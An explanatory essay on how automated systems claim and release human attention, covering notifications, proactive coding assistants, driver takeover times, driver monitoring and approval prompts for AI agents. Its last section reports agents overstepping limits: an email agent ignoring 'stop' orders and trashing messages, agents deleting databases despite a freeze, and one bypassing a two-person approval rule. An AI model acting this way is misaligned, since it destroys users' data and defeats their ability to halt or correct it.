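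The study had 180 participants, all university students, according to TechCentral.ie, which also reports that people get more than 100 notifications a day. If each one slows thinking for seven seconds, that adds up to about 12 minutes a day. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* that the effect was more closely related to how many notifications people received and how often they checked their phones than to their total screen time.

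A person who is slowed down for seven seconds loses less than seven seconds of work. But if a question did take up the full seven seconds in the calendar example, the software should ask only when p is between 0.70 and about 0.77.

Earlier research found that interruptions do less harm between the steps of a task than during a step. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) tested whether all gaps between steps are equally good times to interrupt. They had 48 students sort digits in a fixed sequence of six steps, for example by whether a digit was odd or even. Sometimes a letter task lasting two or four seconds interrupted the students before the second, third or fourth step.

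The researchers expected people to remember the sequence as two groups of three, so they predicted that an interruption between the groups, before the fourth step, would do the least harm. Interruptions before the third step did more harm than those before the fourth, as predicted, but they also did more harm than those before the second. The researchers also expected the third step to be especially hard to resume in sequences that returned to a recent kind of sorting, and it wasn't. So a gap between steps isn't always a good moment to interrupt, and even in a task this simple, the researchers could only partly predict which gaps were best.

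Frequent interruptions can slow people down even on tasks that aren't interrupted. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* compared groups who received between 24 and 214 interruptions during a series of multistep tasks. With more interruptions, people became faster at the interrupted tasks but slower at the uninterrupted ones. Perhaps they were preparing for an interruption that didn't come. If so, an assistant that often speaks up can slow people down even while it is silent, an effect the rule leaves out.

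### Assistants that interrupt programmers

Programming is a good place to study these choices because the software can track what the user is doing. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 people each complete three programming tasks of up to 30 minutes, using a different version of an AI assistant for each. One version responded mainly to requests. Another also started conversations and edited the code on its own. The third did the same, but used its own cursor to show where it was working and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

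The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Participants used 53% of these interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% disrupted them, meaning participants stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or undid it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited for requests, 4.6 for the proactive one and 3.8 for the one with the cursor. The difference between the last two ratings could be due to chance, though eight participants said the cursor helped them follow what the assistant was doing.

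The assistant used simple signs to decide when to speak up, and some worked much better than others. Participants engaged with about two-thirds of its interventions when they had just run their program. At that point they wanted to know what had gone wrong and were ready to stop. The assistant also treated a pause in typing as a sign that the user had attention to spare, but people who stopped typing were often thinking hard.

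Participants ignored about half of the messages sent after they finished a block of code, although that looked like a natural break. Many of these messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the user needed more help. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) distinguishes between events that prompt software to check whether help might be useful and the more specific evidence it needs before offering any. That distinction would have helped here, because finishing a block of code is only a reason to check whether the user might need help.

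Even a well-timed question doesn't help if the assistant mishandles the answer. One participant recalled telling the assistant that they would write a line themselves. It replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers through five days of their normal work. Their assistant was part of Fleet, a code editor from the company JetBrains, and offered suggestions on code quality. It displayed a small notice, and developers chose whether to open the suggestion. The assistant made 229 offers at three kinds of moment:

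- After developers committed their changes, which means recording a finished piece of work, they opened 52% of 155 offers.
- After they wrote an unclear request to the AI, they opened 46% of 35.
- After they rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31% of 39 and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

If opening an offer means the developer wanted it, all three rates are above the 0.20 threshold in the calendar example, so the software should have asked each time. Developers' irritation after rejecting an edit suggests that a question was more disruptive at that point, when they already knew what they wanted to do.

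However, developers may open a suggestion that turns out to be poor. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Some suggestions were useful, including a warning about an error that a developer had missed while following a guide.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy code from conversations that the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds from those they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. Pu and colleagues also found that people took in responses faster from the proactive versions (about 19 seconds) than from the other version (35 seconds). But shorter times could also mean that people checked less carefully, and neither study measured how many mistakes they let through.

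Half of the participants in Pu's experiment came to rely on the assistant and mainly observed and reviewed its work. One noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". Some felt that they understood the code less well and worried about maintaining it later. Participants also didn't finish significantly faster.

An assistant can also learn when to speak. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the delay before a code suggestion according to how developers respond. It aims to reduce "blind rejections", in which people dismiss a suggestion unread because it came too soon. *Proactive Service Agents* warns against treating acceptance as the goal, and the same reliability ratings show why. Software that learns only from what people accept could get better at picking moments when they are likely to say yes without looking closely.

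### Speakers that start the conversation

A smart speaker has only sound, or sound and a small light, so it can't leave a long message on display. Long and Chilton (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, used Case's principles to explain why many owners hardly used their speakers. They collected 127 design guidelines from 35 papers and interviewed 15 owners of devices such as the Amazon Echo.

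Owners mostly used the speakers to play music, set timers and check the weather, which they regarded as trivial. Long and Chilton thought these uses were good examples of calm technology, because they fit around cooking, showering or getting dressed. But the speakers misheard commands, talked too much and were hard to navigate, all of which forced people to pay attention. The largest group of guidelines concerned basic usability, and 20 of them were about preventing errors, for example by confirming which alarm the user wants to turn off.

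These speakers mostly waited for a command. That made many errors easy to notice, since someone who has asked for a song is listening for it and will hear if the wrong one plays. Long and Chilton advised designers to stick to short commands, because the speakers of the time couldn't hold a long conversation.

AI has since removed much of that limit, and newer systems don't wait for a command. GitHub Copilot completes lines of code as the programmer types. *PASK* (2026) describes an agent that follows a stream of information and decides at each step whether to stay silent, offer quick help such as explaining a concept, or draw on its long-term memory for fuller help.

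OpenAI is working on a household device but has announced very little about it. At a 2025 event with the designer Jony Ive, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the first prototypes were finished. He called the design "simple, beautiful, and playful", according to Jacobs in *OpenAI just confirmed its first hardware prototype, built with Jony Ive*.

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's first hardware device would be a portable speaker with no screen that acts as a physical version of ChatGPT. The report relied on people familiar with the project (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's first hardware product is a screenless AI speaker* adds, from the same report, that the speaker would have a camera and access to personal data such as emails, and that it would anticipate its owner's needs and offer information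 unasked. Parts of it would move on their own to make it seem alive.

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to show the device in 2026 and sell it in 2027. In late November 2026 the company still hadn't launched it, according to *מגניבת סודות ועד איומים על ספקים*, ynet's report on the legal fight between OpenAI and Apple over trade secrets. Sen points out in *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device* that the design could still change.

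Sen also quotes Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive, who thinks OpenAI needs its own device because Apple's privacy rules keep OpenAI from getting enough information through a phone. In Horvitz's terms, a camera and an inbox could give a better estimate of p. They might also help the speaker choose when to talk, for example by detecting that its owner is on the phone. But the owner would have to accept a device that watches and listens at home.

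Accounts differ on how calm the device will be. Jacobs describes hardware that works quietly in the background, filters out digital noise and brings up only what is important. The speaker in the Bloomberg report sounds more like a companion that starts conversations. They may be different products, since Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is working on about five. Either way, the software would decide which emails its owner hears about.

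### Who decides what reaches the periphery

In *Reflective Computing* (2026), Md Haseen Akhtar, a design researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad, objects that calm systems already control what reaches the periphery of people's attention, and when, instead of leaving that decision to them. He examined 134 interactive systems to see how well they help people reflect, and concludes that calm technology "reduces demand but does not invite thought".

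Akhtar classed six of the systems as calm or ambient, and in five of them the system set the pace. They averaged 0.3 out of 2 for letting people control it. This evidence is weak because he chose the systems by hand as notable examples, and because he and a second coder initially agreed on who set the pace for only 62% of all the systems, before they settled their differences.

The objection doesn't necessarily contradict Weiser and Brown's rule that the individual must be in charge of moving things between center and periphery, because a display can set its own pace without breaking that rule. The Dangling String sets its own pace, and people in the hallway still decide whether to look at it.

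Choosing what to show is a bigger problem. The artist who made the string chose to display network traffic, but the string reacts to all of that traffic, just as an office window shows everyone who walks past. An assistant that selects messages makes a new choice each time, where the user can't see it. The user then controls less, because they can't bring a message to the center of their attention if it never reached the periphery.

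The case for letting software filter messages is that people can't make every choice themselves. They have to look at a message to decide whether it deserves attention, and in the Lyon experiment the slowdown depended partly on how relevant a notification seemed. A person who judges each of 100 notifications a day keeps control but doesn't get much calm. Weiser accepted that agents suit filtering, and most participants in the mixed-reality headset trial preferred to have software sort messages by urgency.

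How much the software should hide depends on how much harm a missed message would do. Suppose showing an unimportant message wastes 2 seconds of the user's time and hiding an important one wastes 200. By Horvitz's rule, the software should show any message with more than about a 1% chance of being important. Most messages just above that threshold will be unimportant, so a device that shows "only what matters" is likely to hide some important messages too.

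Learning from the user may make this worse. When people dismiss a trivial message, the software learns to hide similar ones, but they can't correct it for hiding a useful message they never saw. Unless it has another source of corrections, the software will get far more evidence for hiding messages than for showing them.

Akhtar's remedy is to let people bring ambient information to the center of their attention when they choose, along with an open question about what it means. He cites Physikit, which turns environmental data into physical displays and lets each household choose what they show. LookOut had a similar option in 1999. In manual mode, it could put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and the user could point at the icon to see what it would have done. This fits Weiser and Brown's rule well, because the user decides whether to look and whether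 to act.

The software could keep all hidden messages in one place and show the user a small random sample. If one hidden message in 100 is important and the user sees five a week, a mistake will turn up about once every 20 weeks. That is too slow to catch anything urgent, so it would be safer to let messages from a doctor or a child's school bypass the filter.

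## Partly automated cars: attention released and then demanded back

A driver whose car is heading for a stopped vehicle has only seconds to react, while a hidden email can often wait a day. Researchers have timed how long drivers of partly automated cars take to bring their attention back from the periphery to the center. In a Level 2 car, the system controls steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over without warning. At Level 3 and above, drivers may do other things while the system monitors the road, although at Level 3 they may still have to take over when the car signals them to.

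Level 2 systems are common. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers, 54% could keep themselves centered in a lane and 68% could adjust their speed to traffic, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford says drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with its BlueCruise system in five years and that they arrive more relaxed, Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

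A Level 2 system makes it easy for drivers to let the road slip to the periphery of their attention, like the engine noise in Weiser and Brown's example, although they are still responsible for watching the road.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can, she wrote, and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

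Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. They also check less carefully once a system has worked acceptably for a long time. An alarm can detect rare faults for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

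Taking over is hard because skills fade without use and people need time to find out what is going on. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has very little information, and the fault often calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training because people rarely get to practice on them, but owners of Level 2 cars usually get no such training.

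Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies even to people who have nothing else to do, while the complacency described in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* affects people who are busy with other tasks. A driver may therefore supervise badly by losing attention while watching the road or by turning to something more interesting.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the event that requires a response, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time available,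 so a slow takeover doesn't always mean they had difficulty taking control.

Comparisons within the same experiments show what else makes a difference:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 seconds longer |
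| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of a second takeover supports Bainbridge's point about practice, but it also means that experiments with repeated takeovers overstate how quickly drivers take over the first time. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

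The average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need, and they are the most likely to crash. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed amount of warning suits everyone, because some drivers need far longer than average. In one experiment they list, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 6.1 seconds.

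At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 meters per second. The takeover time ends when the driver first acts, so the car still has to brake. Braking firmly, at 7 meters per second squared, takes another 55 meters:

| Takeover | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2.72 seconds | 76 meters | 131 meters |
| Slow, 6.1 seconds | 169 meters | 224 meters |
| Slowest in a test without urgency, 25.7 seconds | 714 meters | 769 meters |

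Nearly all of these times come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. On the other hand, the averages in Zhang's analysis leave out people who never responded.

Danger can also continue after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They calculated the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap closes. A car 40 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of four seconds.

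In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Braking takes time to have an effect, so this doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts ended within about two seconds, but a quarter lasted more than five.

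Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking predicts. Perhaps they noticed that it should have slowed down by then, much as Weiser and Brown's driver notices a strange engine noise. But a driver looking at a phone may not notice this.

Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 dangerous cases in which a car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the car's recorded signals omitted it, showed it late or didn't match the video. A dashboard display that relied on those signals might have looked normal.

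### Lights at the edge of vision, and vibration

A strip of LEDs at the edge of vision might be a calm way to call a driver back. Zhang and colleagues included several experiments with peripheral lights that showed the state of the system or the surroundings, and the lights had almost no effect on takeover time. Sound and vibration each brought drivers back 1.41 seconds sooner than a purely visual request, and a car at 100 km/h travels 39 meters in that time. The 1.41-second difference also rests on five or fewer studies.

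Vibration is calm for the passengers, who may not notice it, but it interrupts the driver, which is probably why it works. People can overlook a light while they are reading, or see it and not realize it is urgent.

Another experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues found smaller differences. People watching a video took back control 2.42 seconds after a visual request, 2.18 seconds after a vibration and 1.88 seconds after both together. For people on the phone, the times were 2.56, 2.49 and 2.15 seconds. Vibration alone gave the phone group little advantage over a visual request, but combining the two saved both groups about half a second compared with the visual request alone.

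A faster takeover isn't necessarily better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations could explain some of this, because they make drivers respond faster and also make crashes more likely. Drivers who respond quickly may also act before they understand the situation.

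Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well drivers steered or braked, so their results can't show whether a light strip improves either. They suggest that a signal showing where the hazard is might help, although such signals didn't make drivers respond faster.

An earlier request to take over would give drivers more time, but Liang and colleagues warn that they may mistake a very early one for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin, so someone with a phone in hand would get more warning than someone watching the road. This works only if the car can predict far enough ahead that the driver will be needed.

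### Cars that monitor their drivers

Driver monitoring is meant to prevent the problem by keeping the driver's attention on the road. A dashboard camera tracks the driver's face, and software estimates from the eyes and head whether the driver is looking ahead. If not, the car gives increasingly strong warnings.

In the Ford Mustang Mach-E cars that the NTSB investigated, the first alert came after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A driver who was looking at the instrument panel got a visual alert first, then a stronger one three seconds later. Looking back at the road ended the alert and reset the timer.

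On the night of February 24, 2024, one of these cars was traveling at almost 75 mph (120 km/h) near San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise on. Its driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the car hit a stationary Honda, killing its driver. The NTSB reconstructed where he looked during the last five seconds:

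| Where he looked | Time | Distance the car covered |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds | 47 meters |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 meters |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | 53 meters |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 meters |
| Screen | 1.0 second | 33 meters |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 meters |

These glances at the road were too short for him to recognize the danger, but each one reset the timer. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Like Bainbridge's operators with their logs, he did what the system checked for without taking in what he saw. Neither he nor the car braked. Moments earlier, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

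The second crash, eight days later in Philadelphia, killed two people. The NTSB found that the driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone. Its tests showed that the monitoring system couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. BlueCruise was one of several causes, and alcohol may have played a part in San Antonio too, because the Honda's driver was impaired. But the NTSB found that in both crashes the Ford driver had relied too much on the automation.

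Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism that the monitoring system's design let drivers stay distracted. The NTSB wants national performance standards for driver monitoring and notes that European and insurance-industry tests are already stricter.

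In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 partial automation systems as poor and none as good, as Van Cleave (2024) reported in *Report reveals safety shortfalls in partially automated cars*. Two years later, the institute's head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, told the car magazine Motor1 that its data showed no safety benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with lane centering, and that people were more likely to be distracted when using such technology. Motor1's article, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, presents driver monitoring as the remedy for partial automation, but credits systems that warn of a frontal crash or brake automatically with halving front-to-rear collisions.

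None of these findings shows that monitoring prevents crashes. In San Antonio, the alerts seem to have brought the driver's eyes back to the road without holding his attention there. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, is still planning research on more advanced monitoring. The National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes a proposed simulator experiment with 48 drivers that would compare ordinary monitoring with a system that also tracks heart rate, how the car is being driven and whether the driver has looked at the hazards.

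Regulators have relied on warnings before. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and used a software update to add more driver alerts to Autopilot, its Level 2 system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough. In March 2026 the agency stepped up a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs supervision. That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and can lead to a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

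Another approach is to give drivers more to do by keeping the system on when they turn the wheel, where some systems switch off. An IIHS survey of 1,260 owners found that those whose systems stayed on were 36% more likely to say they would steer within the lane when necessary (Teslarati's *Drivers using ‘cooperative steering’ more likely to stay engaged*). This resembles the small amount of engagement that Yang and Newman wanted from thermostats. But the survey recorded only what people said they would do, and BlueCruise, the system in both fatal crashes, also stays on.

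### When there are only seconds

Bainbridge thought that people could handle some failures by hand if the process could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She wrote that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

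A calm signal is reasonable when a car can predict well in advance that it will need help, for example when it is nearing the end of the roads where its system works. The driver can then finish a sentence and look up. If the car detects a stopped vehicle only a few seconds away, it should brake by itself, since even in an average takeover at 100 km/h, the car travels 76 meters before the driver does anything.

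If the car doesn't detect the stopped vehicle, it can't warn the driver. In the San Antonio crash, automatic braking was switched on but never activated. The NTSB thought the system probably couldn't handle approaching a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Only a driver who was already watching the road could have avoided the crash.

Other systems have had similar crashes. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Stopped vehicles are rare on a highway, and the SEEV model predicts that drivers will look less when they have little reason to expect one. As long as a car can miss such a hazard and can't stop safely by itself, it is unsafe for the driver to pay little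 attention, however well the display is designed.

### Taking the driver out

Some companies want to solve the problem with cars that need no supervision. Passengers can't become complacent about supervising a car if that isn't their job, and they don't have to take over within three seconds. Bainbridge's argument partly supports this approach, because a system that improves but still needs supervision can become more dangerous.

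Suppose a car makes a serious error every 1,000 km, and its driver misses one in 100. That leaves one uncaught error every 100,000 km. A better version makes an error every 10,000 km, but its driver has started to relax and misses one in five. That leaves one uncaught error every 50,000 km, twice as many as before. The better version is safer than the original only if its driver misses fewer than one error in ten. But if it made an error only every 200,000 km, it would be safer than the original even if its driver caught none of them.

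These numbers are invented, and nobody knows exactly how quickly real drivers relax. But the example shows why carmakers might want to skip the stage in which a car drives well enough to make people inattentive but still needs them.

Tesla has begun to do this with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The company put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The same day, the regulator opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A passenger in such a car can relax completely but can't steer away if it heads for a stopped vehicle, so noticing and correcting errors becomes the company's job.

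David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, said in July 2026 that driverless cars had covered too few miles for a broad comparison with human drivers, and that collecting enough data could take several more years (WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026). He thought partial automation could make driving safer but worried that it would encourage distraction. Even if driverless cars prove safer, cars that need a driver's supervision won't disappear soon, because the average car on American roads is nearly 13 years old.

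## Approval prompts: an email agent and a coding agent

An approval prompt asks the user to permit an action before the system carries it out. Each prompt demands attention, which is the opposite of calm, but prompts seem to avoid a problem with partly automated cars, which keep moving while the driver works out what is wrong. The agent takes no action while it waits for an answer, so there is nothing to undo if the user says no.

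This works only if the agent really waits and the user really reads the prompt. In February 2026 an email agent did not wait.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their email and calendars. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), it had done well on a small test inbox for weeks before she connected it to her real one.

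Yue asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced her posts and a screenshot of the conversation. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that an agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working context. When a long task fills that space, the software compacts, or compresses, the text so that the agent can continue, and in this case Yue's instruction was lost.

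At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. A note in one command described a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

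TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 messages. Yue's posts, as Willison quotes them, give no number. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". That is probably an exaggeration, since the agent was targeting older messages and had a list of exceptions.

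Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but her weeks of testing could not easily have exposed the fault, because a small inbox doesn't fill the agent's context. She got no warning that the agent was working without the instruction, and found out only when it began to delete messages.

### Seeing, stopping and undoing

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* helps to separate the things that went wrong. For this study, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents with AI systems into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. One incident can involve several kinds. They use Yue's case as an example of a failed intervention, in which the user recognizes a problem and tries to stop the agent, but does not regain control. Three of their other categories also help to describe what happened to her:

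| Kind of failure | What it means | In Yue's case | Another incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | The user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | She had to ask what it was doing, and could not tell that her instruction was gone | Anthropic's Claude Cowork removed a folder with about 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop |
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | The only limit on the agent was a sentence in the conversation | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes |
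| No effective repair | The user can't undo the action or put the result right | Uncertain | Google's Antigravity agent erased a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin |

The last entry for Yue is uncertain because accounts conflict. Wang and colleagues write that the agent deleted the messages irreversibly, but the screenshot shows notes about trashing them. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover some or all of them.

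The email agent's user could see its commands appearing on her phone, and within a minute she understood enough to object. Unlike the driver in San Antonio, she noticed the error and judged it correctly, but she couldn't stop the agent from where she was. In other incidents, people had no time even to try. For example, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

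Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a conversation is only a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. If Yue's explanation is right, the agent did not weigh her first instruction at all. Her orders to stop, sent in the same conversation, also had no effect.

A prompt built into the software would have been stronger than her sentence, because the agent could not have deleted anything until she pressed a button. But Wang and colleagues list several ways such a checkpoint can fail. The agent may skip it, or the checkpoint may be missing for the one operation that matters. An agent can also inherit a person's authority to pass it. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that required two people to approve the change, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Finally, the person at the checkpoint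 may approve everything.

Because the incidents come from public reports, they over-represent dramatic failures, and the study can't show how common each kind of incident is. People rarely report approving a harmless mistake without reading it. Usage data from a coding agent gives a better idea of how often people approve its requests.

### 97% of prompts and 61% of plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission in its original default mode before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The article describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

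That number alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

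Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code submitted for approval. Part of the difference may be in what the two kinds of request show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts on the market show a raw command on a single line, which is among the least informative ways to present a decision, while plans are among the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run, and the user would have to open the file to know what they were agreeing to.

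A plan also comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about what they want. Some of the 39% must be people who changed their minds or wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that users are good at finding errors in plans.

There is some evidence that users are easily led on larger decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had set up to favor one option or another at random. The analysts went with the favored option 86% of the time. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, but the analysts were supposed to be making them themselves.

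Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's August report, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had run with automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information.

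### The planted command

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out whether people read the prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. They worked in an environment built for the experiment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

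Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alarm fatigue would predict a drop like this, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start, which could explain part of it.

Anthropic also ran the same 1,053 commands through an automated check, which reviews each action before it happens and blocks those that look harmful. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and the rate was similar regardless of how long the session had lasted. The blocked commands included 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone.

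These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the automated check the default for many customers. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, and most of these testers still approved the command.

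Anthropic also compared some real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, but less strongly than a randomized comparison would, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading.

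The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. People in the experiment caught only about one dangerous command in seven, but someone reviewing a single change they know to be critical would probably do better than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. It is unclear how much better, since even testers who had answered few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six.

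### An email and travel agent for people who don't write software

In an independent experiment, people were more attentive but still far from reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

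One group had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40.3% of the proposals that went too far. In a second group, an AI model allowed the actions it judged to be within the task and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven that went too far, and participants approved these seven 46.1% of the time.

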